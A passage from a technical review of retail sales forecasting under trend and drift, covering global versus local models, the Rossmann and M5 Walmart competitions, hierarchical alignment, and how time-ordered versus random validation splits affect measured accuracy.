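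These results show that the network can recover a trend artificially added to the data, but they are weaker evidence about real stores, most of which had no clear trend. For such a store the correct weight is close to zero, and any other value adds an error that grows with distance from the average date. The comparison also favours the trend block, because the listed inputs include the month and the weekday but neither the year nor a count of days. The network without the block therefore had no information about how much time had passed. Adding the date as an ordinary input, or subtracting a straight line from each store's sales before training, might have given part of the same improvement, but the study reports neither. It also does not test the finished network on a period after the validation set.

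Another difficulty is that the study uses the number of customers as an input, with an embedding of 2,853 entries. This column holds the customer count for the same day as the sales being forecast, which nobody knows when making the forecast, and the competition's test file leaves it out. Other work on the data, including *Universal Embeddings of Tabular Data* (2025) and a blog post on trends in a single store, removed the column for this reason.

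The customer count probably lowers the error of both networks, so their RMSE would be higher in actual use. It may also exaggerate the benefit of the trend block. If Pavlyshenko added the trends to sales but not to customer numbers, the count explains much of the real variation, and the artificial trend makes up a large part of what remains. Real growth often comes from additional customers. The count would then already reflect the trend, and the block would help less.

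### Forecasting departures from a store's own level

A simpler approach keeps the same model but changes the quantity it forecasts. The blog post *Dealing with Trends* applies this to one Rossmann store. The store's sales showed no trend, so the post adds an artificial one that reaches roughly 5,000 by the end, about as much as the store sold on an ordinary day. It then trains one set of boosted trees to predict the level of sales and another to predict the change from the previous day. On the last year of data, the RMSPE was 0.116 for the level and 0.075 for the change.

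The difference of 36% was measured on a much easier task than the competition's. Both models forecast one day ahead and receive the previous day's sales, while Rossmann needed forecasts for six weeks. The code also keeps only days that follow another open day, which removes most Mondays. When forecasts over a longer horizon start from the last known value, an unusually good day just before the cut-off raises all of them.

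Averaging several recent values reduces that noise. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) subtracts the mean of the input window from both the inputs and the value to be forecast, then adds it back to the result. With a window of three months, store A's last inputs are 200, 210 and 220. Their mean is 210, so the inputs become −10, 0 and +10. In the training data that pattern always comes before a value 20 above the window's mean, so the forecast is 230. Store B's mean is 120 and its inputs become +10, 0 and −10, so its forecast is 120 − 20 = 100. Rising and falling stores now have different inputs, so the tree can forecast both without the store's name.

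Martínez and Frías tested this on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 competition, using a regression tree with five lags. In about 76% of these series, later values went outside the range of the history. They measured error with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the average error by the average change from one year to the next in the training data. The untreated tree had an average MASE of 7.90. Differencing reduced it to 4.02, and subtracting the window's mean reduced it to 3.39, slightly better than the 3.44 of exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. They differenced only the series selected by a statistical test but subtracted the window mean from every series, so the comparison between the two treatments is not quite even. The gain would be smaller on series like Rossmann's, whose trends were weaker.

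Other methods fit a trend first and model only what is left. *Telescope* (2023) describes an automated system that removes the trend from a series before training XGBoost on the remainder. The forecast can then follow a trend as long as the fitted curve extends it correctly. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* argues that separate trend models become hard to maintain when there are many series and cannot use information from other series. They also work less well on series without a clear trend. Jacobusse's winning model in the Rossmann competition avoided some of these problems by passing each store's fitted line to the trees as an input, so the trees could learn how much weight to give it.

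Fitting a single trend for a group of stores takes less work, but it fails when their sales move in opposite directions. *Analytics of Business Time Series Using Machine Learning and Bayesian Inference* (Pavlyshenko, 2022) describes a model in which stores share one trend and differ only in level. The shared trend for stores A and B would be zero, and the model would forecast 165 for both.

*Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* has a related limitation. It forecasts each group's total sales with Prophet, a package that models trends and seasons, and then divides the total in proportion to LightGBM's forecasts for each series. A and B together sell 330 units every month. If LightGBM forecasts 220 for A and 110 for B, dividing a perfect forecast of the total in that proportion gives 220 and 110 again. The method also separates series dominated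 by trend from those dominated by seasonality, which lowered the error on Walmart's sales from 0.832 to 0.614 on the M5 competition's scale. But A and B would both count as trend series and stay in the same group.

### One model for all stores or many

*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (Montero-Manso and Hyndman, 2020) proves that stores never strictly need separate models, even when they differ. One global function can produce any set of forecasts that local models can produce from the histories of their series. The function takes a store's history as its input, so it can give different forecasts to two stores with different histories. It gives identical forecasts to stores with identical histories, but so would a local method, because it would apply the same procedure to the same data.

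For stores A and B, the global function is very simple:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = 2y_t - y_{t-1}$$

The equation gives 2 × 220 − 210 = 230 for A and 2 × 110 − 120 = 100 for B. The same equation works for both stores because the last two values show whether sales are rising or falling. One value would not be enough, because both A in month 6 and B in month 7 sell 160 units, but the next month A rises to 170 and B falls to 150. Montero-Manso and Hyndman conclude that a global model may need more past values than a local one to express the same forecasts.

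The proof shows that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't show that a particular model can represent it or that training will find it. For example, boosted trees with lagged sales as inputs cannot represent the equation above.

The argument for preferring global models concerns overfitting. Suppose there are K independent series, each worth N independent observations, and that errors lie between 0 and 1. A local method chooses from a set of candidate functions $H_i$ for each series, while a global method chooses once from a set J. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new data is then less than the error on the training data plus

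$$\sqrt{\frac{\log \prod_{i=1}^{K}|H_i| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \;\text{ (local)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log |J| + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \;\text{ (global)}$$

where |H| is the number of functions in a set. With 1,115 stores, N = 100, 1,000 candidate functions per set and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.19 for the local method and 0.007 for the global one. Additional stores hardly help the local method, because each brings a new choice along with its new data. The global method makes only one choice, so it can use a far more complicated model before it carries the same risk.

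The bound doesn't guarantee accuracy after a change in trend, because it only describes how well a model generalises to more data of the same kind. Montero-Manso and Hyndman treat N as an effective sample size that absorbs details such as the degree of non-stationarity. An analyst can therefore compare the two methods without knowing how non-stationary the series are, but the bound doesn't show how much drift will reduce accuracy. It also assumes that the series are independent, but a chain's stores share promotions, holidays and the economy, so a recession would affect all 1,115 at once.

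Their experiments also suggest that overfitting is the main weakness of local models. On standard forecasting datasets, the local models had lower errors than the global ones on the training data but lost more accuracy on new values. On 617 monthly series, one linear equation with 25 coefficients was more accurate than separately fitted ARIMA models with about 1,600 parameters in total. In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, on more than 40,000 retail and supply-chain series with many zeros, a small global neural network called TiDE consistently beat models fitted to one series at a time.

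Global models help most where a store has little history of its own. In the 2019 study, Pavlyshenko added each store's average past sales to the inputs of a model trained on many stores. For one store, the error was 7.1% with two years of history and 5.3% with only three days. One store is not enough evidence that less history is better. Perhaps the average of three recent days happened to be closer to the store's current sales than the average of two years.

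The choice of inputs can undo this advantage. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, kept a fifth of the products out of training and then gave the models those products' recent sales. When LightGBM had a product label as an input, it predicted as little as two thirds of these products' actual sales, and its scaled error rose by up to 0.311. Without the label, the error rose by at most 0.061. The label lets a model learn a fixed sales level for each product instead of estimating it from recent sales. A store label could cause similar errors when a store's sales level has changed.

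Guo and Berkhahn's results on the Rossmann data fit this concern. When they replaced the plain category codes with embeddings learned by a neural network, the random forest's MAPE fell from 0.167 to 0.089 on randomly chosen rows, but only from 0.158 to 0.108 on the latest rows. The forest had been slightly more accurate on the latest rows than on random ones without the embeddings, but was less accurate on them with the embeddings. More precise knowledge of past store levels seems to have helped less when the test rows came from later dates.

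### A Southeast European retailer over 182 days

In *Comparative analysis of modern machine learning models for retail sales forecasting*, Hobor, Brčić and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for narrower models. They used daily sales of hygiene products from 446 shops of a large retailer in Southeast Europe. The data contain 46,841 series, one for each product in each shop. On average, a series covers 727 days, 492 of them without sales. They forecast the last 182 days and added up the daily forecasts by week before measuring the errors.

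They trained each type of model in two ways, once for each of 27 product groups and once for the whole category. They then repeated both experiments after filling gaps in the training data with SAITS, a neural network that estimates missing values. All the errors refer to original validation data. The RMSE values were:

| Model | By group, original data | Whole category, original data | By group, filled data | Whole category, filled data |
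|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 4.833 | 5.045 | 6.027 | 6.107 |
| LightGBM | 4.847 | 4.949 | 10.758 | 7.932 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 7.773 | 14.060 | 15.579 | 7.134 |
| N-HiTS | 12.764 | 13.744 | 16.352 | 7.789 |
| N-BEATS | 13.629 | 13.744 | 15.362 | 7.853 |

The last three are neural networks. On the original data, separate models for each group did better than the pooled model in every case, although the difference was only 2% to 4% for the boosted trees. On the filled data, the pooled model did better for every type except XGBoost. N-HiTS and N-BEATS have identical values for the whole category on the original data, and also on the study's seven other measures. Two different networks are unlikely to produce identical results, so one row may be a copying error.

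Hobor and colleagues call the group models local, but each covers many products and shops. In Montero-Manso and Hyndman's terms, the study compares splitting the series into 27 groups with not splitting them, and both are far from fitting one model per series. The study therefore doesn't contradict the finding that global models beat models of single series. It also doesn't test whether shops with different trends need separate models, because it groups products, not shops.

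Drift probably does not explain the small advantage of the group models. Hobor and colleagues attribute this advantage to product groups having little information to share, and they do not break down errors by week or by whether a group's sales rose or fell. LightGBM's forecasts were 5.6% too low overall with separate models and 11.7% too low with the pooled one, which would be consistent with sales trends diverging between groups. But a pooled model could also be biased because it fits some groups poorly in every period. Comparing the two strategies on held-out days from the training period would distinguish between these explanations.

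The trees' forecasting setup also hid much of any drift. They forecast each of the 182 days separately, using all information up to the day before. If sales rose in the second month, the lagged inputs rose with them. The neural networks forecast all 182 days at once, and Hobor and colleagues report that these networks did no better when they too received daily updates. The paper does not include the reverse test, in which the trees would forecast six months ahead without new sales figures, as a retailer planning half a year ahead would need to do.

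The clearest distribution shift in the study came from the data preparation. In one product group, the filled-in sales had a standard deviation of 0.53 and a maximum of 23, compared with 5.42 and 353 for the original values. Models trained on a mixture of the two were then used to forecast original sales only. LightGBM's RMSE more than doubled in the group models, from 4.847 to 10.758, although the validation period and customers had not changed.

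## The M5 competition on Walmart sales, 2020

M5 was the fifth in a series of forecasting competitions that began in 1982. It used sales from the American supermarket chain Walmart, and 5,507 teams entered on Kaggle between March and June 2020. The sales were real, with no added trends. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports the results and how many teams chose the wrong one of their own submissions.

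Walmart supplied daily unit sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from 29 January 2011 to 19 June 2016. There are 30,490 series, one for each product in each store, and many of them are mostly zeros. The organisers also summed these series by store, state, product category, department and several combinations of these, up to the total for all ten stores, which brought the number of series to 42,840 on twelve levels. Teams only had to forecast the product-store series, and the organisers summed those forecasts to get the rest. The data also included prices, holidays and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food benefits.

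The training data ended on 24 April 2016. The validation period was the next 28 days, 25 April to 22 May, and the test period was the 28 days after that, 23 May to 19 June. Until the end of May 2020, teams could submit forecasts for the validation period and see their scores on the public leaderboard. The organisers then released the validation sales, and teams had a month to refit their models and submit test forecasts without feedback. Only one submission per team counted in the final ranking. If a team did not choose one, Kaggle used its submission with the best validation score.

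### The weighted error

For each series, the organisers calculated the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE):

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{average of } e_t^2 \text{ over the 28 forecast days}}{\text{average of } d_t^2 \text{ over the training days}}}$$

$e_t$ is the forecast error on day t, and $d_t$ is the change in sales from the day before. The denominator is the average squared error, over the training days since the product's first sale, of using the previous day's sales as the forecast. Dividing by it makes errors on a slow-selling product comparable with errors on the total for the whole chain. The final score, WRMSSE, is a weighted sum of these scaled errors. A series' weight depends on its dollar sales over the last 28 days of training data, and each of the twelve levels has the same total weight.

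The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. The top nine levels contain only 154 series but carry three quarters of the weight.

Small errors therefore matter if many products share them. Suppose each product-store forecast has an independent random daily error with a standard deviation of 2 units. These errors largely cancel when the forecasts are added up, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 349 units. If every forecast is also 0.05 units too low, nobody would notice the bias in a single series, but it makes the total 1,525 units too low.

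RMSSE penalises forecasts that are too high and too low equally, and the forecast that minimises squared error is average sales. The argument for multiplying Rossmann forecasts by 0.985 depended on the metric being a percentage error, so it does not apply here. Multiplying forecasts by a factor other than 1 can only help if they are biased in the period being scored.

### Choosing the wrong submission

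The most accurate of the organisers' 24 benchmarks was exponential smoothing, fitted separately to each product-store series and then added up. Few teams beat it, but more of them had made a submission that would have done so:

| Benchmark | Teams whose ranked submission beat it | Teams with any submission that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive (repeat the last value) | 2,666 (48.4%) | 3,510 (63.7%) |
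| Seasonal naive | 1,972 (35.8%) | 2,685 (48.8%) |
| Exponential smoothing | 415 (7.5%) | 672 (12.2%) |

Of the teams that made a submission better than exponential smoothing, 257 (38%) entered the ranking with a different submission that was worse than exponential smoothing. Makridakis and colleagues think the probable cause was misleading validation scores.

The count overstates the problem somewhat. A team with twenty submissions of similar quality will usually find afterwards that one of them suited the test period, and no validation method could have identified it in advance. Also, 2,939 teams submitted only during the validation phase, so some of the poor entries probably came from people who had stopped working on the problem.

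In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) also mentions lost interest as a possible reason so few teams beat exponential smoothing, but suspects that Walmart's pricing mattered more. The chain keeps prices low all year and relies little on promotions, which makes its sales easier to forecast from their own history. Exponential smoothing would be easier to beat at a retailer with frequent promotions.

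### Multipliers above and below 1

Many contestants improved their public scores by multiplying their forecasts by a constant. A contestant who finished 645th recalled that factors above 1 worked best on the public leaderboard, but factors below 1 worked best on the private one. If forecasts are 3% too low in the validation period and 3% too high in the test period, multiplying them by 1.03 corrects the validation forecasts but makes the test forecasts about 6% too high.

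The factor's effect can also grow over the 28 days. Many teams used recursive forecasts, in which the model forecasts one day and then uses that forecast as an input for later days. If a model repeats the sales of the same weekday a week earlier, a factor of 1.01 applied every day raises its forecasts by 1% in the first week and by 4.1% in the fourth.

Not everyone trusted these gains. btrotta, whose solution finished in about the top 4%, reports in *Kaggle M5 competition* using no such "magic" factors. After reading a discussion on the Kaggle forum, btrotta also concluded that recursive forecasts had been scoring well only by coincidence, and instead trained a separate model for each of the 28 days.

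Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, later tested this more systematically. They trained a recursive and a non-recursive LightGBM model on all the product-store series and scored both on five successive 28-day periods, the last two of which were the competition's validation and test periods. For total sales, the recursive model scored 0.213 in the validation period and 0.537 in the test period, while the non-recursive model scored 0.565 and 0.188. Anyone comparing the two on the public leaderboard would have chosen the recursive model, but over all twelve levels the non-recursive model scored 0.510 in the test period, better than the winner's 0.520.

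At the level of single products in single stores, nothing of the kind happened. The recursive model was slightly better in all five periods, with scores between 0.814 and 0.867, compared with 0.827 to 0.872 for the other. Ma and Fildes explain the difference by the way errors add up. If $e_i$ is the error for series i, the variance of the error in the total is

$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_i e_i\right) = \sum_i \text{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

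Training on product sales reduces the first term and ignores the second, which covers about 465 million pairs of series. Bad weather in one region, for example, pushes many errors in the same direction for a while. Of the three models compared, the recursive model had the lowest error correlations in the validation period, but at some levels it had the highest in the test period.

The reversal is therefore not clear evidence of concept drift. The two periods also contained different events, with Orthodox Easter and Mother's Day in the first and Memorial Day and part of Ramadan in the second. In a single validation period, a shared error that lasts a few weeks looks the same as a lasting change. That period covered 30,490 series but gave only one observation of what they had in common, which is too little to choose a multiplier by.

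### Using the total to correct the products

The second-place team also corrected its forecasts, but did not take the size of the correction from the leaderboard. *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts* (Anderer and Li, 2021) describes the method, which Anderer developed during the competition. The method relies on trends that are visible in total sales but almost invisible in the sales of single products.

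Suppose a product sells an average of one unit a day in one store, with Poisson variation, so that the variance equals the mean. If demand rises by 3%, expected sales over 28 days go from 28 to 28.84 units. The standard deviation is 5.3 units, so the rise is too small to detect. Across 30,490 such series, expected total sales rise by about 25,600 units, while the standard deviation of the total is only 924 if the series vary independently. The real total is noisier because products share holidays and weather, but a trend is still far easier to see in the total than in a single series.

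The method has four steps:

1. N-BEATS, a neural network that forecasts a series from its own past, learns from the 24 series on the top five levels. Anderer stopped its training after 10 passes, because it started to overfit after about 12. The next steps use only its forecast of total sales, with the other levels as a cross-check.
2. A separate LightGBM model for each store forecasts every product. Its inputs are prices, events, the calendar and product labels, but no past sales. The error it minimises gives forecasts that are too low a weight of λ and forecasts that are too high a weight of 1.
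3. The product forecasts are added up and compared with the N-BEATS forecast of the total. Anderer repeated the second step for different values of λ between 0 and 2 and looked for the smallest RMSE between the two.
4. The final forecast is the average of five models with λ close to the best value. For the test period the best value was 0.95, and the five were 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99.

Leaving out past sales makes the second step stable, but the trees then receive information about the current level of sales only indirectly, through inputs such as the year and the price. The third step supplies some of the missing information.

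### What λ changes in a forecast

For a forecast f and sales Y, the LightGBM models minimise the expected value of $\lambda(Y-f)^2$ when sales exceed the forecast and $(Y-f)^2$ when they do not. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda\,E[\max(Y-f,\,0)] = E[\max(f-Y,\,0)]$$

An expectile is a generalisation of the mean. The τ-expectile is the value of f at which

$$\tau\,E[\max(Y-f,\,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(f-Y,\,0)]$$

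The two conditions agree when λ = τ/(1 − τ), so the model's target is the expectile

$$\tau = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, τ is 0.5 and the forecast is the mean. With λ = 0.95, τ is 0.487 and the forecast is slightly below the mean. With λ = 1.16, τ is 0.537 and the forecast is above the mean.

Unlike a multiplier, λ does not change every forecast by the same percentage. The effect depends on how much sales vary relative to their mean. For products with Poisson sales, the condition above gives these changes from the mean:

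| Average daily sales | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4.5% | +14.3% |
| 1 | −1.9% | +5.6% |
| 100 | −0.2% | +0.6% |

Slow-selling products thus receive most of the relative correction, whether or not their sales have changed more than those of other products.

Once the sales of the validation period were known, Anderer and Li calculated that the best λ for it would have been 1.16, with a WRMSSE of 0.5291. The alignment had given 0.95 for the test period. This matches the results with leaderboard multipliers, where raising the forecasts helped in the first period and lowering them helped in the second. With a λ of 1.16 in the test period, the forecast for a product selling one unit a day would have been almost 8% higher than with 0.95. The alignment avoided this by comparing the product forecasts with a forecast of total sales for the test period.

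The correction still depends on the N-BEATS forecast of total sales being right. Ma and Fildes found that this forecast had an error of 0.585 in the validation period, worse than either of their LightGBM models, and 0.344 in the test period. The finished product forecasts, when added up, had an error of 0.186, much lower than that of the forecast used to correct them. This is probably because a single number can transfer the average level of the N-BEATS forecast but not its day-to-day errors.

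### Opposite errors in different stores

Store forecasts can be wrong even when their total is correct. The tree's forecasts for stores A and B have opposite biases but already add up to the true total, so aligning them with that total would leave both biases in place.

Anderer and Li publish a table of average errors by state, store and category, but it probably doesn't show whether this happened at Walmart. They present the figures as forecasting errors, with positive values for forecasts above actual sales. The table most likely compares the summed LightGBM forecasts with separate N-BEATS forecasts for each series instead. The errors for California, Texas and Wisconsin are +172.5, −106.1 and −179.3 units, which add up to −112.9, while the error for all three states together is −50.3. Forecasting errors should add up, because the product forecasts and actual sales both add up across states,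 but separate N-BEATS forecasts need not.

Read this way, the table shows that a small difference in the chain's total can hide large differences at individual stores, though it cannot show which stores had biased forecasts. The two methods' forecasts differed by only 50 units a day for the whole chain, but LightGBM's forecast was 247 units above that of N-BEATS for one Californian store and below it for each of the other nine. At least one of the methods must therefore have been wrong about individual stores by far more than the difference in the total suggests.

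In the final scores, the method was the most accurate of the top 50 teams' entries for states, categories and departments, but ranked 48th for single products in single stores. According to Kolassa, it beat exponential smoothing on only 6.7% of all series, at least partly because the team submitted only whole numbers. If a product sells one unit every three days, its average daily sales round to zero. Such forecasts could help with a budget for the chain, but would be of little use for ordering stock for a shelf.

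The fifth-place team used a more local correction, scaling its forecasts so that the average for each department in each store equalled its average sales over the previous 28 days. This uses 70 factors instead of one λ, so it can raise forecasts for a growing store and lower them for a shrinking one. It assumes, however, that the next four weeks will be like the last four. Ma and Fildes found no consistent evidence that such an adjustment improves forecasts, because the bias in one period was a poor guide to the bias in the next.

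Their alternative was to forecast the 70 store-department series directly and divide each forecast among its products in proportion to their sales over the last four weeks. Trends are easier to see in these series than in single products, and each store still has its own forecast. The method's average WRMSSE over the five periods was 0.563, compared with 0.612 for the recursive product model and 0.608 for the non-recursive one, but its error for single products was slightly higher in most periods.

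### The winner's four validation periods

YeonJun Im, an undergraduate at a South Korean university, won by averaging forecasts from LightGBM models. Im trained a recursive and a non-recursive model for each store, each category within a store and each department within a store. This made 220 models in total, six of which contributed to the forecast for any one product.

Im compared the versions on the last four 28-day periods with known sales, looking at both the average error and its standard deviation. Makridakis and colleagues report that the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so Im combined the two kinds. The other teams in the top four also used at least the last four periods for validation, as did most of the top 50.

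Ma and Fildes ran Im's published code on the same periods, which makes it possible to compare different ways of choosing. The table gives the WRMSSE for some of the models, with the four-period average calculated from their results:

| Models | Validation period | Average of four periods | Test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive, by store | 0.474 | 0.606 | 0.667 |
| Recursive, by store and department | 0.569 | 0.584 | 0.548 |
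| Non-recursive, by store | 0.773 | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Average of all six | 0.634 | 0.600 | 0.518 |

On the validation period alone, the recursive models by store score best, but their test score of 0.667 is practically the same as exponential smoothing's, about 0.67. A team could therefore have had a winning combination among its submissions and still have chosen a submission that barely beat the benchmark.

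Choosing by the average score over four periods would have selected the recursive models by store and department, which would have finished around 11th. This is a much better choice, but still not the best one. Their scores also varied less over the four periods than those of the combination, so in these results Im's second criterion would not have selected the combination either. Averaging the six models was a sensible precaution against relying on one kind of model, and it happened to work well in the test period.

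The fourth-place team had scored between 0.509 and 0.656 on the four earlier periods, and it too was surprised that its 0.535 on the test ranked so high. Ma and Fildes call the final rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future competitions use several test periods. Kolassa adds that a leaderboard encourages risky forecasts, because a team loses nothing by finishing 50th instead of 20th, while a lucky period can put it in the top ten. But he also points out that luck cannot explain why so many of the best teams used boosted trees.

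Even a good validation procedure usually tests a slightly different model from the one a team submits. After choosing a method, most forecasters refit it on all the available data, which in M5 included the 28 days of the validation period. Bojer (2022) warns in *Understanding machine learning-based forecasting methods* that nobody has checked the refitted model on new data and that it may perform poorly. Some Kaggle contestants avoid this by averaging the forecasts of the models they validated, but this ignores the most recent sales. Later experiments on the M5 data examined how often refitting is worthwhile.

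### Whether to correct forecasts afterwards

In *Forecasting with trees*, Januschowski, Wang and colleagues (2021) regard the need to correct systematic biases in finished forecasts as a sign of shortcomings that a better model should not have. Yet in their experience forecasting at Amazon, such corrections are "surprisingly hard to beat".

Both views fit the M5 results. Anderer's product models did not use recent sales as inputs, so λ partly corrected for a known gap in the models. Adding recent sales would have been a more principled fix, but the recursive models in Ma and Fildes's experiments had those inputs and still made large errors in the total. A forecast of the total adds information that is hard to get from product sales alone, so this kind of correction is better justified than a factor tuned on the leaderboard.

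It is unknown how much the correction contributed to second place. Bojer recommends ablation tests, which remove one component of a method at a time and measure the change in accuracy. Bojer says adjustments to finished forecasts need such tests. The correction in Anderer's method could be tested by setting λ to 1 and scoring the same models on the test period, but Anderer and Li report no such score.

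## Random and time-ordered splits compared on industrial data

The organisers of the Rossmann and M5 competitions fixed the dates of the split. Other researchers have varied the split itself, using data from several industries. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) first checked 100 datasets that earlier studies had used to compare models for tabular data. Eleven had leaks. In one on bicycle hire, for example, the usual random split lets a model use training rows from almost the same time as the test row. Thirteen were synthetic or of unknown origin, and 25 were not really tables (flattened images, for instance). Among the datasets without such problems, 53 might drift because their data were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split.

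Rubachev and colleagues then assembled TabReD, a collection of eight industrial datasets with dates. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover Moscow house prices, home insurance purchases, loan defaults, and whether shoppers redeem discount offers. The other four come from a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, car journey times and air temperature. None contains store sales. The discount offers are closest to retail in subject, and house prices probably behave most like sales, because they can rise or fall for years. The results are useful evidence about splits, but the effects could differ in size for shops.

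### The same models on both kinds of split

For each dataset, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-ordered splits by sliding a window along the data, and three random splits of the same sizes. On each split, they trained XGBoost, a plain neural network, a neural network with a richer encoding of numerical inputs, and TabR, a network that looks up similar training rows before predicting. They repeated the training with 15 random starting points.

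Scores were generally worse on the time-ordered splits and varied more from run to run. The ranking of the models also changed. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets, most clearly against the network with the richer encoding. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that boosted trees benefit more from random splits, where a model can learn the conditions of a particular week from other rows of that week. A company that compared models on a random split could therefore overestimate how well XGBoost will perform.

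Boosted trees remained among the best models even so. In a wider comparison on time-ordered splits, XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, compared with 3.8 for the network with the richer encoding and 5.0 for the plain one. The discount offers were an exception. There the plain network had an AUC of 0.602 and XGBoost 0.576. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen shopper who redeemed the offer than to one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5.)

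The gap between scores on random and time-ordered splits depends on the metric and the cut-off date. *Aeolus* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models of flight delays and found that random splits raised the AUC by 0.057 on average. For the plain neural network, the AUC rose from 0.600 to 0.645, but the share of correct predictions stayed at about 69%. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports a similar comparison for ad clicks. Random splits raised the AUC of three models by about 0.014 at one cut-off date, but at another the difference was below 0.001 for all three.

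Errors can also fall while the data drifts away from the training data, as Rubachev and colleagues saw for loan defaults. They suggest that the later outcomes may have been less noisy. The model would still have done better if it had trained on data from the later period.

### Where to put the validation period

The test period has to come last because it stands in for the future. The validation data only has to help choose a good model, so in principle it could come from anywhere in the earlier data. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept TabReD's later test periods and changed only how the earlier data was split between training and validation. TabReD uses the latest part of that data for validation. Splitting it at random instead improved the test results of eleven types of model by 2.17% on average. This is consistent with the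 warning from Rubachev and colleagues, which was about random test sets.

Cai and Ye tested three neural networks to find the reason. Moving the training data closer to the test period, with the validation period unchanged, improved the results by 1.62%. Moving the validation period closer to the test period, with the training data unchanged, improved them by 0.59%. Validating on data from before the training period gave results 0.91% worse than validating on data from after it. Since this loss was smaller than the gain from more recent training data, they recommend validating on the earliest data and training on everything after it, up to the forecast date.

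Their protocol improved results by 2.18% on average, practically the same as the random division. Its scores were also more stable, with a standard deviation 17% higher than under TabReD's original split, compared with 154% higher for the random division. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the random figure includes differences between three separate divisions, while the protocol has only one. But an analyst who makes a single random division does face that extra uncertainty.

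The averages depend heavily on two datasets. For XGBoost, the recommended protocol reduced the error on house prices by 8.6% and raised the AUC on discount offers by 7.5%. On the other six datasets, the average gain calculated from the published scores is only 0.04%, and predictions of delivery times became 1.1% worse. House prices and discount offers are the datasets whose rows are most unevenly spread over time, and Cai and Ye say this unevenness undermines their argument for validating on the past. The gains on these two datasets probably came mostly from training on recent data, and little from the unusual position of the validation period.

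Validating backwards assumes that the data changes at about the same rate throughout. This holds for store A, whose sales rise by 10 units every month. A tree trained on months 4 to 12 forecasts 140 for months 1 to 3, when sales were 110, 120 and 130. The RMSE is 21.6, the same as for months 13 to 15. But the forecasts average 20 units too high for months 1 to 3 and 20 too low for months 13 to 15, so a correction based on the validation period would lower forecasts that are already too low. The method would also miss any change that began recently. And if the inputs include past sales, the first training rows contain sales from the validation period, so the analyst should leave a gap between the validation and training periods.

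Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, found some evidence against random validation. They built a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, excluding time-series forecasting, and tuned the models with eight-fold cross-validation. In cross-validation, each part of the data (a fold) serves once for validation while the model trains on the rest. For data with dates, the folds were consecutive time intervals, and for data with groups, such as hospitals, each group stayed in one fold. These folds gave better test results on average than random ones, although the models ranked the same. With time intervals as folds, seven of the eight training runs still include the latest data, so the result is compatible with Cai and Ye's main finding that withholding all of the latest data from training harms performance.

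### Giving the model the date

Cai and Ye also examined what the neural networks learned about time. They measured how much the data differed between days and found weekly cycles, yearly cycles and trends. A plain network's internal representation of the insurance data retained little of these patterns except a weak distinction between weekdays and weekends.

To supply the missing information, they encoded the date t as pairs of waves,

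$$\left[\sin\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right),\ \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right)\right], \quad k = 1, 2, \dots$$

with the period T set to a year, a month, a week and a day. Larger values of k add faster waves, which let the network fit cycles of more complicated shapes. A trainable layer combines the waves, and an optional last input is the same normalised time that Pavlyshenko's trend block used.

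The encoding improved three networks by an average of 0.54% when added to the new validation protocol. Entering the date as a plain number made them 0.05% worse, and entering the year, month, day, hour, minute and second separately made them 0.39% worse. The plain network improved most, by 1.31%, and about three quarters of that gain came from house prices. A network that already had a rich encoding of its numerical inputs improved by only 0.01%. Boosted trees could use the waves to learn seasons, but the normalised time would not help them follow a trend. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) treats the choice of validation data and a model's adaptation to time as largely separate, so a better encoding would not compensate for a poor validation period.

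### When cross-validation works as well

Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, studied how closely validation error matches the error on later data. The study used simulated series, which allow exact control over what changes. Each series had 10,000 values and followed an autoregressive process, in which each value depends on the few before it. Either the mean, the strength of this dependence or the size of the noise changed over time, with 1,000 series for each kind of change. The last fifth of each series was the test period.

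The table gives the typical difference between the estimated and actual test error for linear regression, in percentage points of unexplained variance. The figures are square roots of Schnaubelt's mean squared errors. "Growing window" is rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window.

| What changes | Random cross-validation | Cross-validation in blocks | Growing window | Last 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
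| Nothing | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| The mean wanders | 15.2 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| The dependence weakens steadily | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| The dependence rises and falls in cycles | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

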